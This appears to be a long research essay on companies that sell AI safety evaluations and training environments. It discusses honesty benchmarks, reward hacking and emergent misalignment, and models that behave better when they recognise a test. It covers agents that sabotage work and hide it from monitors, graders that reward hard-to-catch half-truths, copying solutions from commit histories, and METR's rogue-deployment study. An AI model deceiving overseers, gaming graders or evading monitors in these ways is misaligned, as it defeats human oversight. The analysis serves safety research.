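Honesty can be measured separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a model as lying when it contradicts its own belief in order to mislead someone. They first give the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may have changed, but the method shows that a supplier can build an honesty test that a lab can't pass just by making its model know more. Staff at Scale AI helped build MASK, so general data suppliers can make such tests too.

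*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, supports the same conclusion. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability, using as its measure of capability a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. A year earlier, Ren, Basart and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard, under its previous name, as a test of alignment, and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability.

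*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found preliminary signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also found that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. An environment that only teaches a model to spot danger could therefore leave its behaviour largely unchanged.

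*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a small, exploratory study, compared models' scores on two knowledge exams with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher exam scores completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Among 21 models, those with higher scores were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (exam scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among seven models (−0.64), but not among 18 (0.02). Ren, Basart and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their smaller correlations deserve some caution too.

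Wang and colleagues also found that the same test can appear to measure capability under one scoring method but not under another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels the unsafe ones. Models' overall accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The correlation was only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that models correctly labelled harmless. A supplier could truthfully report whichever figure better supported its sales pitch.

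R-Judge's official score, called F1, has another weakness. It combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 0.527. Its F1 is then

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models, although the policy requires no judgement. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, has the opposite flaw. It counts a failed attempt as safe, so a less capable model can appear safer than a more capable one that attempts the same tasks.

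*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal tests did not follow this pattern, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A supplier that sells refusal training should therefore measure both kinds of refusal, because the training may simply make a model refuse more often, whether or not a request is harmful.

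One of their examples comes from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ren, Basart and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind in 2024 for presenting scores on one part of BBQ as a safety result.

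Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if an AI model graded both than if both claimed to test the same thing. So if a supplier shows that its new honesty test agrees with an older one, the reason may be only that the two tests have similar graders.

Habryka's objection therefore holds up well for products that make models more accurate or teach them facts about ethics, but less well for those that target conduct. More capable models don't reliably lie less or stay within their authority, so a supplier can't assume that progress will solve these problems. Buyers can check part of this by asking how a product's scores correlate with capability under each scoring rule, across more than a handful of models.

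### How tests become training material

When a lab buys a test as software, it receives the tasks and the grader, which is all it needs for training. Public benchmarks are also turned into training environments. According to Barber and Denain, Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A researcher at one of the newer labs told them that the best people to create training tasks are probably those who make benchmarks that people actually use. If so, a good tester already has the skills to make and sell training material.

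The test can influence a model even if the lab never trains on it. Suppose a lab produces five versions of a model, each honest in 70% of situations, and gives each a 100-question honesty test. Chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of the five will score around 75% on average. If the lab releases that version and quotes its score, it reports an improvement that doesn't exist. Over many rounds, this selection can also favour versions that happen to suit the test's quirks.

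A lab can also openly order a thousand new tasks like the ones its model failed. Halluminate already works this way in finance. If the test measures honesty, a safety-minded founder might want exactly this, because the model gets more practice at reporting failure. But the original test then becomes weaker evidence of honesty, because the lab has prepared the model for that type of question.

With dangerous skills, the main worry is the training itself. If only the final flag counts, a model that never completes a cyber range learns nothing from it. Partial credit makes the range a better warning system, but it also lets the model learn hacking from incomplete attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts find a password worth 0.25 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.0625, so under the training method used in the invoice example, those two attempts get an advantage of +0.19 and the rest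 get −0.06. The model becomes more likely to find the password, and after enough training it may reach steps that it could not reach before.

Suppliers, like their products, can drift from safety towards capabilities. *The case for AGI safety products* describes a company that starts by selling safety evaluations, finds that labs also want capability evaluations and RL environments, and moves towards those because they pay better. At each step the founders can tell themselves that the extra revenue will fund more safety work. According to the post, this may be true, but it is very hard for founders to tell when it is.

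Withholding some tasks offers limited protection. MASK has 1,000 public examples and 500 private ones. If a model does much better on the public examples than on equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set. But if the developer trained on newly written tasks of the same kind, both scores would rise and the comparison would not detect it. An outsider who tests a model on a lab's servers must also send the lab the private questions and trust it not to keep them.

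Contracts could forbid a lab from training on a test or ordering close copies of it. A lab that pays for a benchmark to be made, as OpenAI did with the maths benchmark FrontierMath, could accept such a limit in return for seeing the problems. Barber and Denain report on prices and exclusive rights but describe no such clause. Their interviews suggest it would be hard to enforce, since some sellers don't know how customers use their environments. A supplier that keeps the tasks on its own machines and returns only a report would have less to enforce, but it would have to turn down the larger sale of the tasks and the grader.

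## Does training on safety-themed environments make models safer?

If a lab trains a model in an environment that rewards it for stopping when it lacks permission and for admitting that a job isn't done, the model's score in that environment will probably rise. But a supplier can build only a limited number of situations, and the model is safer only if it also behaves better in situations the environment doesn't include.

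### The case for this training

The best defence of these products is a LessWrong comment replying to Habryka under *AI safety undervalues founders*. The comment describes safety-themed environments as one part of "prosaic" AI safety, which means making the most of today's training methods without waiting for a new theory. In this programme, a lab trains its models to behave well but doesn't train away alarming passages in their written reasoning. It also audits the models for hidden tendencies, monitors them after release and limits what they can access.

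The commenter argues that careless misconduct hides the deliberate kind. For example, suppose an AI agent does 100,000 jobs and wrongly reports success on 5,000 of them out of carelessness and on 10 because it is sabotaging the work. If a monitor flags all 5,010, only about one alarm in 500 points to sabotage, and the people who read the alarms will soon stop expecting to find any. If training cuts the careless cases to 50, there are 60 alarms and one in six is sabotage. The lab can investigate 60 cases properly, and it can make the monitor stricter and still handle the extra alarms.

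This works only if training removes the careless cases without making the deliberate ones harder to find. If the model also learns to hide nine of its ten acts of sabotage, the monitor raises 51 alarms, only one of them for sabotage. The model then appears much better behaved, but the lab misses most of the sabotage it was looking for.

The author also thinks that honest models might help safety research more than capabilities research. A researcher trying to make a model train faster can time it, and will soon find out if an AI assistant praised a bad idea. Arguments about a future model's motives are much harder to check, so an assistant that flatters the researcher could do lasting damage there. The author is unsure about this, and the opposite could be true, since a more candid assistant is useful in any laboratory.

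If AI improves gradually, better-behaved models also give labs more chances to catch early attempts at deception and more time to use mostly trustworthy models for safety research. The author thinks there is a more than 50% chance that prosaic work, done well, will lead to AI systems that are more competent than people and aligned enough to take over aligning their successors.

The weakest part of the case for these environments is the assumption that good behaviour in them carries over to a model's deeper aims. The author only suspects that some environments reduce real misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developers intended), and only until AI becomes far more capable than people. Habryka is much more pessimistic. In the comment that began the exchange, he claimed that Kimi K2, an openly released Chinese model, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models of the time, and about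 as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. He doubted that progress on safety would look any different if the people doing applied safety work at the labs had never worked there. Kidd replied that he didn't think Anthropic's safety work was worthless. Another reader asked Habryka for the basis of the comparison, and whether it was an investigation in which Kimi K2 was less likely to feed users' psychosis.

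The two sides are partly talking about different things. Habryka cares about what happens when a model becomes superintelligent, which no experiment on current models can settle. The commenter's argument requires training to keep working only until AI systems can do good safety research, and experiments can provide some evidence about that.

### When a model learns to cheat

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If learning to cheat a grader has this effect, a coding environment whose grader can be cheated can make a model less safe, even if nobody sold it as a safety product.

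Two studies from late 2025 report rates measured in labs' own models. Apollo Research and OpenAI published one on training against scheming in September, and Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a more recent test of whether cheating spreads. The model learned to reward hack in only some of the training runs. In those runs, misalignment rose clearly at about the point where the hacking began, while the other runs showed no such rise. The timing is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the change, although runs that discover a hack may differ from the rest in some other way.

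The experiment also tested two remedies. One, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. In the invoice example, the lab might tell the model that the exercise is only about satisfying the checker, by whatever means. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat gets practice at following instructions rather than breaking them. The inoculated models in *Shallow Beliefs* still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

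For the other remedy, the researchers tried to make the model believe the same idea by training it on artificial documents in which reward hacking is compatible with being an aligned model, a method called synthetic document finetuning. To check whether the model had adopted the belief, they asked it directly, tested how widely it applied the belief, tried to argue it out of its position, and showed it its own hacks to see whether it approved. On every check the model expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, but the training did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

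Suppliers whose products teach models good principles have to measure the models' conduct, preferably in situations that look nothing like the training. The obvious test is to ask a model about those principles, perhaps with some pressure to abandon them, but this isn't enough. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a model that did well on checks like these even though the belief didn't have the effect the researchers wanted.

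Inoculation prompting may also look better than it is. If every training task contains the sentence that permits cheating, the model could learn to cheat only when it sees that sentence. It would then pass a test that leaves the sentence out, but a user who happened to write something similar could bring the cheating back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers of this kind. Maxime Riché and nielsrolf raised a related problem in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*.

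The same thing could happen with an environment that rewards restraint. If the forbidden password is always in an old email, the model may learn not to use passwords from old emails but still use one it finds in a configuration file.

Because cheating is linked to wider misconduct, an ordinary supplier that sells copies of accounting software with carefully built graders may do more for safety than one that sells a sloppy honesty environment. It may not deserve much credit for this, since the imaginary lab with no interest in safety would also pay for sound graders, but the graders would still affect how the trained model behaves.

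### Models that recognise a test

A trained model may hide misconduct when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose that whenever a model fails a job, there is a 20% chance that it reports success. A lab trains it on honesty environments, and afterwards it is always honest when it recognises a test but behaves as before when it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the lab will measure a false-report rate of

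0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20% = 2%

The lab sees a tenfold improvement. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its customers see no improvement at all.

Simulated offices contain many clues that they aren't real. For example, the company has only a dozen customers and no history before last month, the one email that matters is easy to find, and a password has been left where an agent will need it. A person would notice these clues after a few exercises, and a model in training may go through thousands. Learning the clues can also help the model score well, because they help it work out what the grader rewards. The commenter who defended these environments acknowledged the danger, and said that good prosaic work requires labs to try to avoid environments that make models too aware of their situation.

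Testers can look for this problem in a model's written reasoning. In the example above, they could collect 1,000 failed jobs and separate those in which the model remarks that it may be in a test. If 900 jobs contain the remark and none of them has a false report, while 20 of the other 100 do, the overall rate of false reports is 2%, but the rate among jobs without the remark is 20%. However, a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the jobs without the remark may differ in other ways, such as being shorter. The method no longer works if the lab has trained its models to stop making such remarks.

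Testers can also make some tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, and check whether the model behaves worse on them. A good supplier could sell this as a service. But once the lab trains on these tests, the model may learn to recognise them too.

### One faulty detail in the invoice task

The grader for the invoice task checked the accounts and gave full marks if the model had corrected the amount from $1,200 to $1,020. The same task could instead have a grader that reads the model's final message and gives full marks if the model reports that it has corrected the invoice. A supplier might make this change because reading a message is easier than inspecting a database, and the two graders will give the same score whenever the model is honest.

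Suppose the model makes eight attempts. In two it corrects the invoice and says so. In one it fails and claims to have succeeded, and in the other five it fails and admits it. The grader that reads the message gives three attempts a 1 and five a 0, for an average of 0.375. The table shows the resulting advantages, along with those from the original grader and from a third that checks the accounts and subtracts a point for a false claim.

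| What the model did | Grader checks the accounts | Grader reads only the message | Grader checks the accounts and penalises false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the invoice (2 attempts) | +0.75 | +0.625 | +0.875 |
| Failed and claimed success (1 attempt) | −0.25 | +0.625 | −1.125 |
| Failed and admitted it (5 attempts) | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

With the faulty grader, the update reinforces lying as much as doing the work, and makes honest admissions of failure less likely. Writing a false sentence is also easier than finding an email and editing the accounts, so lying will probably increase faster than doing the work. Suppose that after more training the model lies in six attempts out of eight, does the job in one and admits failure in one. The average reward is then 0.875. The lies and the real success each get +0.125, while the honest admission gets −0.875.

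The original grader doesn't reward lying, but it gives a lie and an honest failure the same score, so the model has no incentive to be honest. It is a sound test of bookkeeping, but a lab that wants honest models needs the third grader or something like it.

The graders differ most on tasks that are too hard for the model. If one of eight attempts ends in a lie and the other seven in an honest admission of failure, the original grader gives every attempt 0 and the model learns nothing. The faulty grader gives the lie an advantage of +0.875. The third grader gives the lie −0.875 and each honest admission +0.125. A supplier of honesty environments could therefore use the impossible tasks that other suppliers throw away.

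A simulated office has an advantage for this kind of training because the supplier built it and knows what is true there, so the grader can check the model's claim against the office's accounts. Human reviewers who read a progress report from a real office often have no quick way to do that.

The advantage shrinks when a false claim is vague, such as a report that the model has "addressed the discrepancy", because the grader will sometimes misjudge it. Let d be the chance that the grader catches a lie. A caught lie earns −1, and an uncaught one passes for success and earns 1, so lying earns on average

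(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

An honest failure earns a reward of 0, so lying earns more on average whenever d, the chance that the grader catches the lie, is below 0.5. Suppose the grader catches 90% of blunt lies but only 20% of half-truths. A blunt lie then earns −0.8 on average and a half-truth earns +0.6. Training will push the model from blunt lies towards half-truths, and the grader will record fewer lies as this happens.

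This is the weakest point in the case for safety-themed environments. Training with a grader like this one leaves the lies that are hardest to catch, and a lab whose monitors have the same blind spots won't detect them. A heavier penalty helps, since deducting four points for a caught lie makes lying a losing strategy once d exceeds 0.2. But d is exactly 0.2 for half-truths in this example, and a heavy penalty also means an honest model loses more points when the grader falsely accuses it.

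### How common are faulty graders?

Reward hacking was still the buyers' main worry, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." This is harder to ensure at scale. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the number one bottleneck, and a researcher wondered how a supplier can be sure its contractors aren't just getting a language model to write the tasks.

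Labs don't publish fault rates for the environments they buy, but a public benchmark from a large supplier gives some indication of how common faults are. In Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects and are graded by running tests on the resulting code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for the older benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

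An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the software then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither would have caught a broken task that the filter missed.

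The faults were of four kinds. Some tests rejected correct work because they demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed, and others misled the model. The fourth kind was tests that checked too little of the requested change, so incomplete work could pass. Only this kind resembles the invoice grader that accepts a false report. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks).

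The other faults may also do harm in training. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Both minimums exceed the number of tasks whose tests check too little, so models have probably also been passing tests that demand unstated details.

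A model can do this by luck, by remembering the published solution, or by looking for the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a task during training. Seven solve the problem correctly but fail the test because they use a different name for some component. The eighth passes by finding the original programmer's solution in the history and copying it. The copy gets an advantage of +0.875, and the honest solutions get −0.125 each. An overly strict grader can therefore reinforce cheating, just as a lenient one can.

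*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reached a similar view to OpenAI's. The independence matters because another company made the benchmark, and a lab has some interest in blaming its models' failures on the questions. The audit found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because the request was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmer had used. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

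Some evidence also suggests that passing the tests is a low standard. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026), a blog post, reports that the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed an automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected about half. The grader's success rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some of the rejected changes may still have fixed the problem, because maintainers can also reject working code that is badly organised. But a model that learns only from such graders isn't directly rewarded for anything they don't check.

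The 30% figure may not hold for private environments. A supplier with a paying customer may check its tasks more carefully than the makers of a public benchmark, or it may rush. But even the rate for tests that check too little would matter at the scale of real training. At that rate, a set of 24,667 coding tasks, the number DeepSeek used for V3.2, would include about 1,000 to 2,300 that reward unfinished work.

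OpenAI traces many of the faults to how the tasks originated. Programmers wrote the original requests for colleagues, often during a long discussion, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. Outside that setting, the request and the test may no longer match. An environment designed from scratch avoids this problem, which is an argument for paying a careful supplier. The audit also relied heavily on AI agents to find the faults, so checking has become cheaper and suppliers have less excuse for skipping it.

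### Has anyone tested a supplier's product?

*Shallow Beliefs* supports the claim that learning to cheat can spread to other misconduct, and that one added instruction can largely prevent this, at least in the tests it used. The benefits the LessWrong commenter hopes for are inferences. A model that lies less is plausibly easier to monitor and better at safety research, but a lab can't tell from this whether a particular environment produces such a model or one that just lies more carefully.

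No published study seems to compare copies of a model trained with and without a safety environment that a lab bought from a supplier. The SWE-bench Pro audit examined a supplier's product, but it counted faulty tasks and did not measure how training on them affects a model. The commenter knew of people working on the comparison by leaving such environments out of training to see whether something frightening emerges.

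To test the honesty environment, a lab would need to train several copies of a model with it and several without. In *Shallow Beliefs*, some runs learned to hack and others didn't, and this clearly affected how misaligned the model became. If the lab trained only one copy of each kind, and only the one without the environment happened to discover a hack in an unrelated coding task, the environment would look far better than it was.

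The comparison would also need many tests. If the environment cut the rate of false reports from 5% to 2.5%, a lab would need about 900 independent attempts from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small supplier could afford the attempts but not the training runs, and it has no access to the lab's unreleased models. The labs can do the training runs and have the models, so for now only they, as the customers, can find out whether these products work.

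## How do a supplier's incentives differ from a research organisation's?

Only the labs can run that comparison, so everyone else depends on what labs and testers choose to tell them. A supplier earns its income by selling to labs, whereas a research organisation is funded by donations, grants or public money, so in principle it can publish something a lab dislikes and still pay its staff. In practice, research organisations also need things from labs, and some take their money.

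### Who pays, and who chooses the questions?

METR, a non-profit that studies whether labs are on track to lose control of their AI agents, says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It can't take donations from employees of frontier labs, and it refuses compensation for its risk assessments. The rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

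Labs do give METR access to their models and a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for using a model. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for testing the labs' models. An annoyed lab couldn't stop METR paying its staff, but it could make their work slower and more expensive by withdrawing this support.

Because donors pay its salaries, METR can do studies that no customer would order. In February 2026 it began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they monitored their agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that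 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very robust against the labs' countermeasures. Each lab might have paid for a private study of its own agents, but had little reason to pay for a public one that also covered its competitors.

A supplier can suggest a test, but it earns money only if a lab buys it, and most of the demand is for training tasks in coding and office work. Suppliers also have tighter deadlines, because an environment that arrives after the training run has ended is worth little to the lab. METR can spend months on a question and does not plan to repeat the rogue-deployment study until late 2026. The labs' schedules still affect METR, though, because it also tests some models shortly before release.

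### Who may publish an unwelcome finding?

When a lab buys an environment or commissions a private report, it normally decides who else will see the results. A research organisation usually wants to publish, but it may have to negotiate for permission. Under its earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for review and approval. In the 2026 pilot, the labs had no right to approve the public report and received a draft only a week before planned publication.

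The labs still had a good deal of control over what METR published. Each lab decided which of its confidential information METR could include, and could redact or anonymise the rest. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A lab could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. If five labs joined a study under these terms and the tester found a serious problem at one of them, that lab could leave, and the published report would accurately describe four labs without serious problems. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot.

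METR says openly that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions too. METR seldom pushed back on redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between labs, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Andon Labs tells founders the opposite about suppliers' leverage.

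METR's account shows that a tester can feel pressure from a lab without being paid by it. A supplier has the same need for access and also needs the lab to keep paying it. If its contract is confidential, it may not be free to describe the pressure.

Access matters less when a model is already on sale. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence even though it refused direct requests on the same topic. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that helps fund FAR.AI, Google responded by building its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gives this account to explain a $500,000 grant, so it has reason to choose a success. A supplier under contract might have achieved the same fix, perhaps before release, but it might have had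 to keep the finding confidential. Other labs would then have had no warning to check their own models.

### Why would a safety organisation become a company?

Apollo announced its change to a public benefit corporation in January 2026, explaining that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It also expects safety to become a large market as AI agents spread through the economy, and it wants to help shape that market. Its first products, built by a separate team, are tools for observing and controlling AI coding agents. Philanthropists continue to fund its governance work and some of its research.

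Luthien, a younger organisation that made the same change, had more pressing reasons. It was still waiting for US tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible, and grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents. It had also joined Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies.

A research organisation that relies on donations may get most of its money from one donor. Epoch AI publishes a list of its larger donations. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million since 2022, and about 96% of that came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Losing that funding would hurt Epoch far more than losing one customer would hurt a company with fifty. Kidd adds in *AI safety undervalues founders* that safety grantmakers have sometimes deliberately limited the growth of young organisations, while frontier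 labs grew two- to threefold a year.

A company can also hire faster, because investors may fund salaries before it has any revenue. This matters when it competes with labs for staff. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree as labs kept raising pay. METR has since shown that a non-profit can compete. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top labs. But few safety non-profits can raise that much, and a non-profit has no shares to give its staff.

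A supplier's most important advantage may be that labs use what they buy. A researcher can publish an excellent method for catching AI agents that sabotage code, but a busy lab may never implement it. A company can turn the method into software, connect it to the lab's systems and fix it when it fails. Its staff then learn how the lab works and may see unreleased models months before outsiders do. Supporters of safety startups also value the quick feedback. A founder can find out within weeks whether anyone will pay for a solution to a small part of the safety problem, while a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea was useful.

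If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, these advantages are large. A company that puts a mediocre monitor into every major lab this year could prevent more harm than a non-profit that publishes a better design next year, even if the company criticises its customers too little in public. Selling to other businesses could also make a company less dependent on the labs. Most sellers of environments have only one to three customers, so they depend on a few labs much as Epoch depends on its main donor. Apollo intends to adapt its monitoring tools for the much broader group of businesses that use AI agents. A bank that buys such a tool wants to know when an agent misbehaves, and has no interest in protecting the reputation of the lab that made the agent.

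### What do investors want in return?

Investors in young companies expect most of them to fail, and make most of their money from a few that grow enormously. Suppose a founder could sell honesty tests to a handful of labs and be certain of building a company worth $20 million. Selling general training environments instead would give the founder a 5% chance of building a company worth $1 billion, and otherwise the company would be worthless. The second plan is worth $50 million on average. An investor with 30 independent companies like it has about a 79% chance that at least one succeeds, and so has good reason to prefer it.

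A commenter under Kidd's post argued that this reasoning is dangerous in AI safety because an investor can't lose more than the original stake, but the harm a company does to the world has no such limit. If the second plan speeds up dangerous capabilities, the investor doesn't bear the resulting harm. The commenter concluded that founders in this field should be averse to risk, which is close to the opposite of what venture investors look for. Kidd replied that safety startups can seldom do much harm.

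Another commenter doubted that there are many good ideas to invest in, arguing that it is very hard to think of a safety company that venture investors would fund, so founders who try will tend to come up with ideas that sound good and achieve nothing. Kidd conceded that the commenter might be right, and named one for-profit he likes, the interpretability company Goodfire, and one he probably doesn't, Softmax. A third commenter worried that founders who test their ideas on investors and incubators will only hear what everyone already believes and end up starting another evaluation company, because a neglected problem is usually one that people haven't noticed. Kidd would welcome more evaluation companies. He counted only three or four safety evaluation organisations of a decent size, which isn't many for the models and dangers they have to cover.

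I think the replies are strongest when combined. If few products are both profitable and useful for safety, a company that has taken investors' money and can't sell its first product will probably switch to one that sells but is less useful for safety. *The case for AGI safety products* describes a drift from safety evaluations to training environments. This can happen without bad faith, because the company has to pay its staff and its board expects growth.

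Apollo has tried to guard against this by reserving one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. For now, Kokotajlo can ask awkward questions and resign publicly, but the other two directors can outvote him. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

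A commenter under *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* suggested that a startup could limit its profit incentive by selling someone the option to buy it for $1 billion, so that its owners would gain nothing from making it worth more than that. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had tried something similar by capping its investors' profits, and that it hadn't worked. The founder who wrote the post had been moving Coordinal Research towards non-profit status over the previous two months, and was still wondering whether that was a mistake.

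### Whom do non-profits have to please?

Non-profits face outside pressure too, though not from customers. A commenter under Kidd's post named three sources of feedback for safety non-profits: funders, the labs themselves, and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter thought all three mostly pushed non-profits in the same direction. In their view, anyone who wanted to grow a lot needed Open Philanthropy, whose outlook was close to Anthropic's, and labs strongly influenced what counted as impressive work because much of the field's best talent already worked there. A non-profit founder who follows these signals may end up doing what labs want without selling them anything.

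The commenter had more hope for people who start an organisation reluctantly, because they see research that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. Kidd liked the comment and replied that MATS tries to counter these pressures by choosing mentors who disagree with one another and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest.

Some research organisations also sell to labs. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting such work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the results will be public. It charges at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its partners. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters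 most. This hedge is sensible, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in that progress.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's best-known work for a lab, the FrontierMath benchmark, shows how a non-profit can lose some of its independence. Epoch created the benchmark, a set of very hard maths problems, with the help of outside mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Many people who were impressed by this didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

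Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but cited "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training." Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them, and could see all the questions and solutions except for a hold-out set of 50. Epoch also said that it had approached several other potential funders first.

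People at OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3, and no evidence has emerged that they did. But outsiders could not check, and the hold-out set was still in development when OpenAI announced the score. Even a finished hold-out set of 50 problems gives limited protection. If a model scores about 25%, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its results on 50 hidden problems and on 250 that the lab has seen. Only a larger gap would be good evidence that the lab had trained on the problems.

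In April 2025, Epoch published its own score of only about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI had released. The two tests used different versions of the model, different sets of problems and different amounts of computing, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. But Epoch was willing to publish a result that must have been unwelcome to its funder. It has also committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. OpenAI's ownership of the questions and the secrecy in the contract had nothing to do with whether Epoch made a profit, and a commercial supplier that had refused those terms would have been more independent.

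### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

Some of the best evidence on whether payment corrupts testers comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, and reported the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

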